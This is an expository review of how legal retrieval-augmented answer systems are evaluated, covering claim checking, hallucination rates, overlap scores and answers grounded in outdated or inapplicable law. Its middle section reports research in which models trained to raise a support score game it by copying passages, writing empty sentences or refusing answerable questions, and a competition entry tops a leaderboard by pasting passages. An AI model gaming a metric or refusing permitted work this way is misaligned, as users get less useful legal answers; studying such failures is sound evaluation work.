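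These results may not apply to a live legal tool, however. The claims came from answers that the expert had already approved as correct, so the unsupported ones are probably not typical of the mistakes a tool makes. Because only one expert labeled the claims, we can't tell how often a second lawyer would have chosen a different label. The checker is also old, and the results from New York suggest that a current model would do better, although the two tests use different claims and sources.

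### Why faithful answers scored badly against the reference

Das and colleagues also used this kind of claim checking to compare eight retrieval systems. One paired BM25, a keyword search method, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On the GDPR questions, the retrieved passages supported 93.3% of the claims in its answers (faithfulness), but the reference answers supported only 45.0% (precision).

The gap looks alarming, but most of the claims that failed to match the reference had support in the retrieved text. They made up 55% of the total, which divides as follows (with a small rounding difference):

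- 48.5 points had support from a passage that also supported part of the reference answer.
- 2.0 points had support only from irrelevant passages.
- 4.6 points had no support from any passage.

Some of the first group may be real legal errors, such as an exception that did not apply to the question. But an accurate answer can also have low precision if it says more than the reference does. If a user asks when a company must report a data breach, and the answer correctly adds what the report must contain, the addition lowers precision unless the reference includes it.

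Long answers are especially affected by this. GPT-5 with the same search method averaged 17.9 claims per GDPR answer, while the GDPR reference answers that the team split into claims averaged 8.3. An answer with 18 accurate claims, including all eight from the reference, would have a precision of about 44%. GPT-5's actual precision was 49.6%.

The checker's mistakes could lower precision further. It missed more than a quarter of the entailed GDPR claims when it compared them with the source, so it probably also misses some matches with the reference answers. The 45.0% therefore does not measure the share of the system's statements that were legally correct.

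Butler and Butler, whose results appear in the first section, found a much smaller gap between groundedness and correctness. They asked whether the answer entailed the reference, so additional material did not count against an answer. The direction of the comparison can change the result substantially for the same answers.

### Hallucination rates with and without neutral claims

In August 2026, Das and colleagues reanalysed the answers from the same eight systems. Their main rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim, whether neutral or contradicted. They also report a strict rate that counts only contradicted claims. In the table, E5 is an embedding-based search model.

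| System | GDPR, main rate | GDPR, strict rate | Civil code, main rate | Civil code, strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 20.8% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 20.8% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 32.1% | 27.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
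| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 5.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

On the GDPR questions, leaving out neutral claims lowers most of the rates considerably and changes the ranking. E5 with GPT-5 has the second-highest main rate, at 36.2%, but the lowest strict rate, at 5.3%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that this system often added unsupported material but rarely contradicted the law it had retrieved.

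However, the strict rate is higher than the main rate in five of the 16 comparisons. That would be impossible if both came from the same labels, because every answer with a contradicted claim would also count towards the main rate.

The likely explanation is that the two rates use different comparisons. The main claim-level rates are identical to the hallucination rates in ClaimRAG-LAW, which count a claim only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. The strict rates seem to come directly from a checker's contradiction labels. If so, the strict rate could include a claim that the main rate leaves out because the reference answer supports it.

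Contradiction is also the label RefChecker got wrong most often in the expert test. It applied that label to about 8% of the GDPR claims and 7% of the civil code claims that were not contradicted. If the strict rates per claim, which range from 0.9% to 8.8%, rely on the same labels, false alarms could account for most of them. The main rates are safer to use, although they also depend on automatic labels.

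Even the main rates may not compare the language models fairly. For the civil code, the BM25 search supposedly found passages supporting about 65% of the reference claims when paired with Llama or Mixtral, but more than 90% when paired with GPT-4 or GPT-5. The search runs before the model writes, so the choice of model should not affect this figure. If Llama and Mixtral really did receive worse passages, their high hallucination rates with BM25 are partly due to the search.

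A follow-up with 142 questions written by a legal expert also changed the order of the systems. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest main rate on the original civil code questions, at 8.3%, but its rate on the new ones was 33.8%. E5 with GPT-4 now had the lowest rates, at 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code. Llama still tended to do worst, which supports Das and colleagues' conclusion that the main trends held up, but the best system changed.

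In the study, 1.5% of the claims in GDPR answers from BM25 with GPT-5 were hallucinated, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. Most of these were long answers with one or two such claims. A groundedness score averaged over claims or sentences could therefore be close to perfect while a fifth of users receive an answer with an unsupported claim.

### The missing test on unedited answers

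As of December 2026, no published test seems to compare overlap with retrieved passages against legal experts' labels on unedited answers. Several studies come close, but each differs in an important way.

The most favourable result for overlap is in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law. Human graders scored 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. Their grades correlated at 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE, which both count shared word sequences, but only at 0.32 with embedding similarity. The link between grades and overlap weakened but remained when the analysis controlled for solution length.

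These measures compared each solution with a reference solution, and the graders also used a rubric based on that reference. A solution that followed the expected steps would share the reference's vocabulary and earn a good grade. A solution can overlap with a statute, however, and still apply it wrongly. The correlations are also far above the 0.09 to 0.20 that Enguehard and colleagues found on contract questions.

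*KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), from South Korea, offers encouraging evidence for LLM judges. It contains 226 questions, most of which require combining several statutory provisions. Its score uses a language model that reads the question, the answer and the governing provisions together, and it had a correlation of 0.85 with human judgments. This supports giving an LLM judge all the relevant law at once, but it does not provide an error rate for overlap with the same provisions.

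*HalluDetect* (2025) is closer to everyday use because it covers legal conversations with several turns. Human reviewers marked which detections were real hallucinations and which hallucinations the detector had missed. However, the reviewers were language experts, and both detectors chosen for comparison were trained models, one of them a newer version of Vectara's classifier. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, legal experts scored a sample of answers without seeing the automatic scores, but the models had answered from memory, so there were no retrieved passages to compare the answers with.

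Existing methods could fill this gap. Trautmann and colleagues already had answers from a working legal product, the passages those answers were based on, and lawyers who could judge whether the answers matched the passages. But they used only the answers that the lawyers had approved and had GPT-4o create the failures. The answers that lawyers rejected during development would have been a better test of overlap, because they contained errors the product had actually made.

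## What happens when systems are tuned to raise the score

Developers who have a score that is easy to compute will probably use it to choose between prompts, search settings and models, and may train a language model to raise it. All of these uses favour changes that raise the score, whether or not the answers improve. When the score depends on shared wording, the simplest way to raise it is to copy more of the retrieved passages.

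### Copied sentences are usually supported

Copying gives some information about groundedness. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, using RAGTruth, a general, non-legal collection of model responses in which people had marked the unsupported parts. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that also appeared in the passages. They counted all other sentences as authored, meaning the model had worded them itself.

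Among 131,087 sentences, 1.9% of the copied ones contained an unsupported statement, compared with 12.2% of the authored ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copied wording to 0.6% in the tenth with the most. Heavy overlap is therefore a fairly good sign that a sentence is supported, provided the model hasn't been tuned to copy.

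The rates could be worse in law. A sentence can count as copied even when half of its words are new, and replacing "may" with "must" takes only one new word.

Copying raises the share of supported sentences in a predictable way. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. The passages support a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. The share of all sentences that they support is then:

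R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n

If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, n_c/n, this becomes:

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

The human labels give s_c = 0.981 and s_a = 0.878, so R = 0.878 + 0.103ρ. A model that copies a fifth of its sentences has an R of about 0.90, and one that copies four fifths has an R of about 0.96. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 4%, but the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

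Selecting answers by R increases copying even without training. Pham and colleagues had four models write eight answers to each question, then picked the answer with the highest share of supported sentences. The picked answers contained more copied text for every model and every set of questions.

### What training on support did to the answers

Pham and colleagues then trained models to raise R with a common method called GRPO. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a checker (here an entailment model with 7 billion parameters) computes R for each. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on a set of factual questions that need longer answers.

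| Training | Sentences the checker accepted | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| To raise R | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| To raise R, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| To raise R, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

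(The copying column counts words in shared five-word runs, so it is not the same as ρ, which counts sentences. The last column is the exact-match rate, the share of the expected short answers that appear in the model's answer.)

Training on R alone brought the score close to the maximum, but the answers became much less useful. By the end, 81.0% of them had no authored sentence, up from 15.4%. A 14-word answer made of one copied sentence can get the maximum score because R doesn't fall when an answer leaves something out.

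A model can also get a high R without copying. Under the same training, Llama-3.1-8B copied less than before and came to write sentences such as "A song was released." The checker accepted 99.8% of its sentences, but the share of expected answers found fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

### Why the penalties moved the problem

The drift penalty discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour. In theory, the best model under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Pham and colleagues set β to 0.04. With that setting, if two equally likely answers have R values of 1.0 and 0.9, the first becomes about 12 times (e^2.5) as likely as the second.

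That factor is the same whether the first answer scored higher because it was better written, copied more, or left out a risky sentence. A stronger penalty would weaken both the incentive to copy and the incentive to write better-supported sentences. In the experiment, the penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers got shorter.

The copying penalty lowers R by a multiple of the answer's copied share. Pham and colleagues set the multiple equal to the gap between s_c and s_a, so that a copied sentence would score no higher than an authored one. This removed the advantage of copying, but an empty sentence still scored as high as an informative one. The model began to refuse most questions, and the checker must have accepted most of the refusals as supported, or R couldn't have reached 92.0%.

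Many of those refusals were wrong. Pham and colleagues had an LLM judge review 3,821 refusals by models trained with the copying penalty, and in 47.2% of cases the judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question.

A different training method, which compares pairs of answers and rewards the one with the higher R, also increased copying, from 38.8% to 53.4% of words. Copying still rose to 44.9% when both answers in each pair had copied about equally. This is probably because the checker accepts authored sentences more often when they stay close to the source. It accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled a passage sentence, compared with 74.8% of the third that least resembled one. Part of that gap probably exists because close paraphrases contain fewer errors, but part may come from the bias towards shared words that McCoy and colleagues found in entailment classifiers.

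### Giving credit only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of its wording is copied.
2. The checker does not accept it when given only the question. This removes sentences such as "A song was released" in answer to a question about a song.
3. The checker accepts it when given the passages. The credit is larger when the checker is more confident.

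Authored-Sentence Credit also compares individual sentences during training, whereas ordinary GRPO compares whole answers. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported authored sentences and one unsupported sentence. Their R values are 1.00 and 0.67, so ordinary GRPO makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in the second answer less likely. Authored-Sentence Credit ranks each sentence against all the others written for the question, and always places those that fail a test last.

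Averaged over five sets of questions, the method changed Qwen3.5-9B as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported authored sentences per answer | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Authored sentences that an LLM judge found unsupported | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Words copied | 28.1% | 22.2% |
| Words per answer | 97 | 109 |
| Refusals | 4.9% | 0.2% |

The share of expected answers found hardly changed, at 44.9%. Without the copying test, 33.3% of the words were copied, more than before training. Removing the test against the question alone raised the error rate on one set of expert-written questions from 3.7% to 7.5%.

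People confirmed the improvement, though they found more errors than the judge did. They checked one sentence that Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself for each of 250 questions. The passages did not support 24.8% of these sentences after training, compared with 33.2% before. The judge's rates for the same model and questions were 17.4% after training and 27.9% before, so its low error rates for Qwen may also be too low.

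The drop in refusals would be a concern for a legal tool, which should report when a search fails to find the governing statute. Most of the original models' refusals were appropriate, because the passages did not contain the answer. Models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit answered most of those questions anyway, and the judge usually preferred the original refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate objective that rewards justified refusals.

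### The competition that copying won

Something similar happened in financial regulation, though no one trained a model on the score. In the RIRAG-2025 competition, research teams retrieved passages from Abu Dhabi Global Market's rules to answer compliance questions. The competition ranked the answers by RePASs, a score that combines entailment, contradiction and coverage of obligations. *Shared Task RIRAG-2025* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on 446 questions that the teams had not seen.

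Chasandras and colleagues entered three versions of their system. The first used RePASs's own obligation detector to find the important sentences in the retrieved passages and pasted them together. The second had a language model reword the obligations. The third generated several answers, kept the one with the best RePASs score, and revised it to remove contradictions and cover more obligations.

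| Answer | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations pasted together | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Best of several answers, then revised | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| Obligations reworded by a model | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |
| The organisers' GPT-4 system | 0.310 | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.455 |
| The regulator's own experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |

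The answers made of pasted sentences scored higher than the experts' answers. The experts answered a different set of questions, so the exact gap means little. But a score that ranks a list of extracts above a regulator's answer is a poor guide to which answer a compliance officer should read.

RePASs rewards copying even though it never counts shared words. A sentence entails itself, so one copied from a passage scores well on entailment. Contradiction stays low because rules seldom contradict each other. Copying the passages' obligations into the answer also covers them almost automatically.

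Entailment accounts for about 53% of the gap between the pasted and reworded answers, obligation coverage for about 46%, and contradiction for 1%. The surest way to raise coverage is to paste in every obligation the search returned, including the irrelevant ones.

The winning team, Malviya, Dhingra and Singh (2024), pasted whole passages into its answers. *MST-R* reports that joining the retrieved passages scored 0.947 on the dataset's public questions (the same figure as in the table, by coincidence), while answers written by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41. The joined passages still scored 0.801 after the team removed the punctuation between sentences, which turned the whole answer into one very long line. The team's best entry in the competition scored 0.973, and the organisers list an "identity function", which returns its input unchanged, among the team's methods.

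Malviya and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate how relevant, direct and detailed the answers were. The order reversed, with 3.91 for Llama's answers and 2.82 for the pasted passages. One reason could be that the judge saw the question, which RePASs never uses. A system that retrieves the rules on suspicious transactions and pastes them in reply to a question about office hours gets the same RePASs as if the user had asked about suspicious transactions. The ratings don't prove that Llama's answers were legally better, however, because no lawyer reviewed the answers and they left out most of the obligations.

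### An overlap score rewards copying directly

With RePASs, copying works because of how entailment checks behave. With an overlap score, copying is the thing being measured. Pham and colleagues' test for a copied sentence is itself an overlap check, with shared five-word runs as the measure and 0.5 as the threshold. Every copied sentence passes this check and every authored one fails. To turn the identity into a formula for the overlap score, replace s_c with 1 and s_a with 0:

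overlap score = 0 + ρ(1 − 0) = ρ

This version of the score equals the share of sentences that are copied. In a ten-sentence answer, replacing an authored sentence with a copied one raises the expected share of supported sentences, based on the human labels, by about 0.01. It raises the overlap score by 0.10, nearly ten times as much. Word containment is looser, and some authored sentences pass it, so the incentive to copy is weaker, but copying is still the surest way to pass.

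No published study seems to have trained a legal model on an overlap score, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. There is little reason to expect a smaller effect than in Pham and colleagues' experiment, where the checker, unlike an overlap score, could accept a good paraphrase.

Suppose a developer compares two prompts, asking the model to quote the guidance in one and to explain it to a tenant in the other. The quoting prompt will usually get the higher overlap score, even if both answers are accurate and tenants understand the explanation far better.

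### Scores that penalise copying

The competition's organisers acknowledge that RePASs handles verbatim text badly, and Gokhan and colleagues suggest penalising too much of it. A penalty can work in an entailment-based score, because entailment and copying are measured separately, but it cannot fix a pure overlap score, where ρ is itself the copied share. Subtracting λρ leaves (1 − λ)ρ, so copying still raises the score if λ is below 1 and lowers it if λ is above 1. Either way, the score does not show whether an authored sentence has support.

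Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, use a penalty of this kind outside law. They had language models rewrite sentences from fact-checking articles to make sense out of context, for example by replacing "he" with a name. A model could get a high entailment score by returning the sentence almost unchanged, so they multiplied entailment by the share of wording that was new:

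score = entailment × (1 − word containment)

Of the six models Sahitaj and colleagues tested, Qwen3-14B had the highest average entailment, at 0.91, but scored only 0.03 because it changed the sentences so little. Llama 3.3 70B had lower entailment, at 0.67, but the best score, at 0.21. Sahitaj and colleagues note that the formula is unfair to sentences that needed no rewriting because they already made sense on their own.

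Legal answers would have this problem constantly. With the invented entailment probabilities from the tenancy example, the paraphrase about an unsigned letter would score 0.72 × 0.90 = 0.65, which is reasonable. But the accurate copy of the notice rule would score 0.98 × 0 = 0. So would the sentence that reversed the signature rule by dropping "not", because all of its words were in the passage too. The formula would give a correct quotation and a dangerous misquotation the same mark. (Sahitaj and colleagues test whether the rewrite entails the source, whereas a legal check would test the reverse, but the penalty has the same effect either way.)

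Pham and colleagues exclude copied sentences from the credit, which has a similar drawback if the method is used to score finished answers. A model would get no credit for quoting the exact statutory test. The method makes sense for its intended purpose, training a model to write better sentences of its own, but it doesn't measure how good a legal answer is.

### When a lawyer wants the extracts

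One reply is that a legal tool should copy its sources. The exact wording of a statute often matters, and a lawyer can check an extract faster than a paraphrase. Malviya and colleagues point out that missing a regulatory requirement can lead to severe penalties, so a compliance officer might well prefer to see several unnecessary provisions than to miss one. Pham and colleagues also accept that ordinary rewards for supported sentences are enough where users want verbatim quotation.

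This is a good reason to show extracts but a weak reason to tune a model to raise an overlap score, because a program can print the retrieved passages exactly without a language model. Training is also a poor way to get complete extracts, since neither R nor an overlap score penalises omissions. Qwen3.5-9B's answers shrank to 14 words and contained fewer of the expected facts, which would leave a lawyer who wanted all the conditions of a duty worse off.

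If a tool returns only extracts, every sentence passes and the score is always 1.00, whether the tool picks the governing provision or a neighbouring one on the same subject. The developer would instead need to measure how well the tool selects provisions, for example by having lawyers mark which ones each question requires.

Extracts also leave the reader to work out how the provisions fit together and apply to the facts. For example, the homeless applicant who has asked for a review needs to know whether the council must house them in the meantime. An answer might quote four sentences from section 188 of the Housing Act and then add, "You asked for a review on Tuesday, so the council can choose whether to house you until it decides." At a containment threshold of 0.7, this answer scores 0.80 because only the last of its five sentences fails. Deleting that sentence raises the score to 1.00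 but removes the only part that answers the applicant's question.

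## When the retrieved passage is the wrong law

The checks described so far compare an answer with the retrieved passages, but they don't test whether those passages contain the law that governs the question. An answer can follow a repealed version of a statute, another state's rule, an overruled judgment or a general rule whose exception applies, and still get a perfect score for overlap or entailment. Such an answer would be grounded in the computer-science sense but misgrounded in the legal sense that Magesh and colleagues use.

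### An email sent in February 2025

In Germany, a tenant can object to a landlord's notice of termination on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024, section 574b of the Civil Code required the objection to be in writing, which means a letter with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, "text form" has been enough, which includes email. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a test question about this change. A landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, the tenant objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord wrongly replies that an email doesn't count.

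In simplified English, the two versions might read:

- **Until 31 December 2024:** "The tenant must declare the objection to the termination in writing."
- **From 1 January 2025:** "The tenant must declare the objection to the termination in text form."

Suppose the system's collection still holds the old version of the rule. An answer that repeats it has a word containment of 1.00 and also passes an entailment check. An answer that states the current rule scores only 0.83, because "text" and "form" don't appear in the old passage, so it would fail at a threshold of 0.9. If both checks use the current text instead, the entailment check should reject the outdated answer, but that answer's containment falls only to 0.91, so it would still pass the containment check.

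Keeping only the current law in the collection causes the opposite error. In another of Prior and colleagues' questions, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time. An exception for certain traffic offences took effect on 24 August 2017. A system that held only today's code would find the exception and call the order lawful, and the passage would fully support that answer.

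### Current law that does not apply

A passage can also be up to date but still the wrong one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. The next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. If the search returns only the first paragraph, the answer "You have 30 days to appeal" looks well supported. Someone who asks on day 35 might then give up an appeal they could still file.

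Splitting a statute into passages can separate a rule from the text it applies to. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives the example of Article 150 of the Brazilian Constitution. Item VI(b) lists religious entities and temples, but the prohibition on taxing them comes from the opening clause and the item above, which may be in a different passage. An answer that copied the list would score 1.00 without stating any rule.

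Language models also confuse jurisdictions when they answer from memory. In *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave another US state's value for 25 of 153 policy facts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. The strictest count gave 15 and 8. Retrieval should help if the collection labels each passage by state. Without those labels, the search can return another state's statute, and the wrong value will then pass a groundedness check.

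### Dated versions of French tax law

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, August 2026) presents a benchmark that isolates the effect of the version of the law. It collects 32,436 versions of articles from the French tax code, its annexes and the book of tax procedures. Its 209 scored questions each ask for a figure, such as a threshold or an allowance, that applied on a particular date. Such figures change over time. The headline rate of corporation tax, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. The scored questions use more obscure figures because the models tend to remember the corporation tax rate.

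Two filters made the questions hard. Cymbler and colleagues dropped any question that a model answered correctly from memory in any of four attempts. They also dropped questions whose correct figure still appeared in the current article, apart from one that they kept as a control. They then tested 11 models under four conditions:

| What the model received | Correct article and figure | Applicable version retrieved |
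|---|---|---|
| No documents | 3.0% | – |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% | 0% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% | 100% |
| Five articles found by a search, each in the version for the date | 98.3% | 99% |

The 2.7% is partly a result of the test's design, as Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge, because the filter removed nearly every question that the current text could answer. It therefore does not estimate how often ordinary legal tools get the law wrong. The comparison between the second and third rows is more informative because the article and prompt are the same, and changing the version raises accuracy to almost 100%.

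The last row suggests that a working search can find both the article and the right version. But 84% of the questions include the article number, which makes the search easier, and the search model is proprietary, so other teams can't rerun it.

Cymbler and colleagues did not measure groundedness, but a model given the current article could copy its figure exactly, and both overlap and entailment checks would accept the answer. In principle, a system could score close to 100% for groundedness on these questions while getting almost all of them wrong.

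Having the right version helps less when the question requires more than finding a number. Prior and colleagues had models decide short cases under older German law. Their retrieval systems took the date from the question and searched only the versions in force on that date. On cases that depended on a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 got full marks for the outcome 35% of the time without documents, 64% with web search, and 79% or 81% with dated retrieval, depending on the search method. DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 44% or 50% with dated retrieval. Web search did not help GPT-5.2, which got full marks 47% of the time with it and 50% without documents.

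### Matching figures by rule instead of using a judge

Cymbler and colleagues scored the answers with a program rather than an LLM judge. The program standardised French number formats, then used a text pattern to find the article number and checked for the correct figure within a set tolerance. An answer had to contain both to count as correct.

They worried that a judge would share the models' bias towards current law and accept today's rate as the answer for 2018. A fixed rule prevents that mistake, and anyone who disputes a result can check the dated text of the statute. The figure has to be right, but the article number adds little to the test because most questions already contain it.

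Prior and colleagues' results suggest that the worry is reasonable but overstated when the judge has a reference answer. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to compare each answer with one approved by legal experts, and a legal expert independently scored 192 of the same answers. Agreement was good overall (kappa 0.751) and higher on whether the outcome was correct (0.860), but only 0.549 on whether the answer relied on the right provisions. Of the three question types, single-provision questions about older law had the lowest agreement (0.696). A bias towards current law would cause many errors on those questions, though other difficulties could also explain the lower agreement.

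Matching by rule is better for rates and deadlines, but it can't assess whether an answer correctly explains why a police order was unlawful. A judge with a dated reference answer seems good enough for that. A judge that sees only the retrieved passages and the answer is less reliable, because it has no information showing that the passages are out of date.

### Separating search errors from writing errors

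When an answer is wrong, a developer needs to know whether to fix the search or the language model. Two benchmarks from 2026 approach this differently.

In CanLegalRAGBench, published in May, Zhao and colleagues tested models under two retrieval conditions. The models received either text from only the cases that annotators had used for the expert answers, or whatever the search found in the full collection. An LLM judge measured groundedness, the share of each answer's claims that the documents supported, and accuracy, the share that the expert's answer supported.

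| Language model | Groundedness, annotated cases | Groundedness, search results | Accuracy, annotated cases | Accuracy, search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.4% | 76.6% | 58.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 79.8% | 74.5% | 62.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 74.9% | 71.0% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

Switching to the search results lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points but groundedness by only 2 to 5.

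Retrieving the wrong law explains only part of the lost accuracy. An answer based on a different but relevant case can be sound and still fail to match the expert's claims, much as faithful answers had low precision in ClaimRAG-LAW. When experts reviewed the search results for 30 questions, they found relevant cases that the original annotations had missed. Even with the annotated cases, around 40% of the claims had no match in the expert's answer, and better search would not fix those mismatches.

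Only some of the unsupported claims were hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues examined a small sample of unsupported claims from the best-grounded model in each condition (Gemma with the annotated cases and Gemini with the search results). About 58% of Gemma's were hallucinations, including confusion between "shall not" and "may not", and the rest were valid background or concluding statements. About 40% of Gemini's were hallucinations, and the rest were grounded statements that combined several texts but differed too much from the originals. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated that the true hallucination rate was between 8% and 29% of claims.

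Legal RAG Bench, published in March, sorts individual answers instead. Butler and Butler call an answer a hallucination if the passages don't support it. They call a grounded but incorrect answer a retrieval error if the search missed the annotated passage and a reasoning error if the search found it.

The final column below is the minimum number of wrong answers that a groundedness check would have passed. I calculated it from their published totals by subtracting the number of ungrounded answers from the number of incorrect ones. The true number could be higher because some of the ungrounded answers may have been correct.

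| Language model | Search model | Annotated passage found | Ungrounded | Incorrect | Grounded but incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 5 | 5 | 0 or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 4 | 23 | At least 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 8 | 25 | At least 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 Embedder | 86 | 3 | 7 | At least 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Text Embedding 3 Large | 52 | 13 | 24 | At least 11 |
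| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 53 | 18 | 27 | At least 9 |

(There were 100 questions, so the figures are both counts and percentages.)

With Text Embedding 3 Large, the two language models were wrong about equally often, but GPT-5.2 gave more than three times as many ungrounded answers as the other model. Butler and Butler count ungrounded answers as hallucinations even when the search missed the passage. They also conclude that failed searches trigger many hallucinations, so their retrieval-error label understates how much harm the search does. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the documents and measuring what happens, but their method can't identify which part of the system caused a particular error.

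Neither benchmark tests for outdated law. Butler and Butler used a single edition of one Australian state's manual. Zhao and colleagues write that they largely ignored the temporal relevance of cases and the precedential value of the courts that decided them. A system could therefore do well on either benchmark and still rely on an overruled case in practice.

### When the scoring source decides the result

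A program can also check citations against an outside source, such as a database of every statute that courts have cited. This avoids relying on the retrieved passages, but the result then depends on what the database contains. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much the database's contents affect the result.

Ovcharov put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four language models and extracted the statute articles they cited. The score was the share of those articles that appeared in a database built from Ukrainian court decisions. Ovcharov scored the same answers against two versions of this database, one with about 467,000 citation records and one with 331 million.

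| Language model | Score with the small database | Score with the large database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 |

With the small database, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be fabricated, compared with 0.1% to 1.1% with the large one. The ranking of the four models also changed, but with only 100 questions, none of the differences between them was statistically reliable with either database.

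The small database was missing real law, particularly articles that courts seldom cite. If a database contains a random share p of all citation records, the chance that it includes an article cited k times is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The small database had roughly one record for every 700 in the large one. At that rate, an article that courts had cited 100 times would have a 13% chance of appearing in the small database, and one cited 1,000 times would have a 76% chance. A model that correctly cited a rarely cited article would therefore usually lose points for it.

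Ovcharov also tested LEX Chat, a legal assistant that retrieves text from the same court decisions used to build the database. It had the highest score with the small database, 0.873. Ovcharov first took this as evidence that retrieval improves citations, but withdrew that conclusion in the revised version of the paper. A system that retrieves those decisions will tend to cite the articles in them, which are also in the database, so its score rises whether or not the articles answer the question. All 54 of LEX Chat's citations that failed the check against the small database turned out to be real.

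The study can't show how much of LEX Chat's lead came from the shared source. With the large database, LEX Chat scored 1.000, only 0.011 above the weakest model, and it cited no statute on 21 of the 100 questions, compared with 6 to 9 for the others. But a shared source is an even more direct problem for sentence overlap, which scores an answer against the same passages it was written from.

Incomplete records similarly distort tests for answers from the wrong jurisdiction. *Right Number, Wrong State?* counted three to five times as many wrong-state answers when it left out the correct state's past values and alternative figures. Without those records, an outdated value from the right state can be mistaken for another state's current value.

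Even the large database only shows that a court has cited an article. Four citations failed the check against it. Two were to article numbers beyond the end of the relevant code, one was to a real article that no court in the database had cited, and Ovcharov couldn't classify the last, which may be a repealed provision. The paper defines tests for relevance and for validity on a given date but doesn't run either.

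### Tests for date, jurisdiction, authority and completeness

To find the errors in this section, a legal tool needs to check that each passage was in force on the relevant date, comes from the right jurisdiction, has the authority the answer gives it, and doesn't leave out a rule that changes the result. A program can do much of the checking for dates and jurisdiction if the collection has good records. Checking authority is harder to automate, and checking for missing rules is the hardest.

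To filter passages by date, the developer can store every version of a provision with its start and end dates, then reject any version that was not in force at the relevant time. Choosing that time can require legal judgment. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispute decided in 2023 about a guarantee made in 2016. China's Civil Code took effect between those dates. The older law usually governs earlier events, but there are exceptions.

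Huang and colleagues tested nine models on samples from 51,956 Chinese judgments and scored how well each model's choice of provisions and versions matched the court's. Every model scored above 0.70 when the court had applied the new code and below 0.25 when it had applied older law, yet all nine correctly answered more than 80% of multiple-choice questions about the transitional rules. Hints about temporal law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from at most 0.15 to about 0.5, which is still too low to let a model choose the applicable law.

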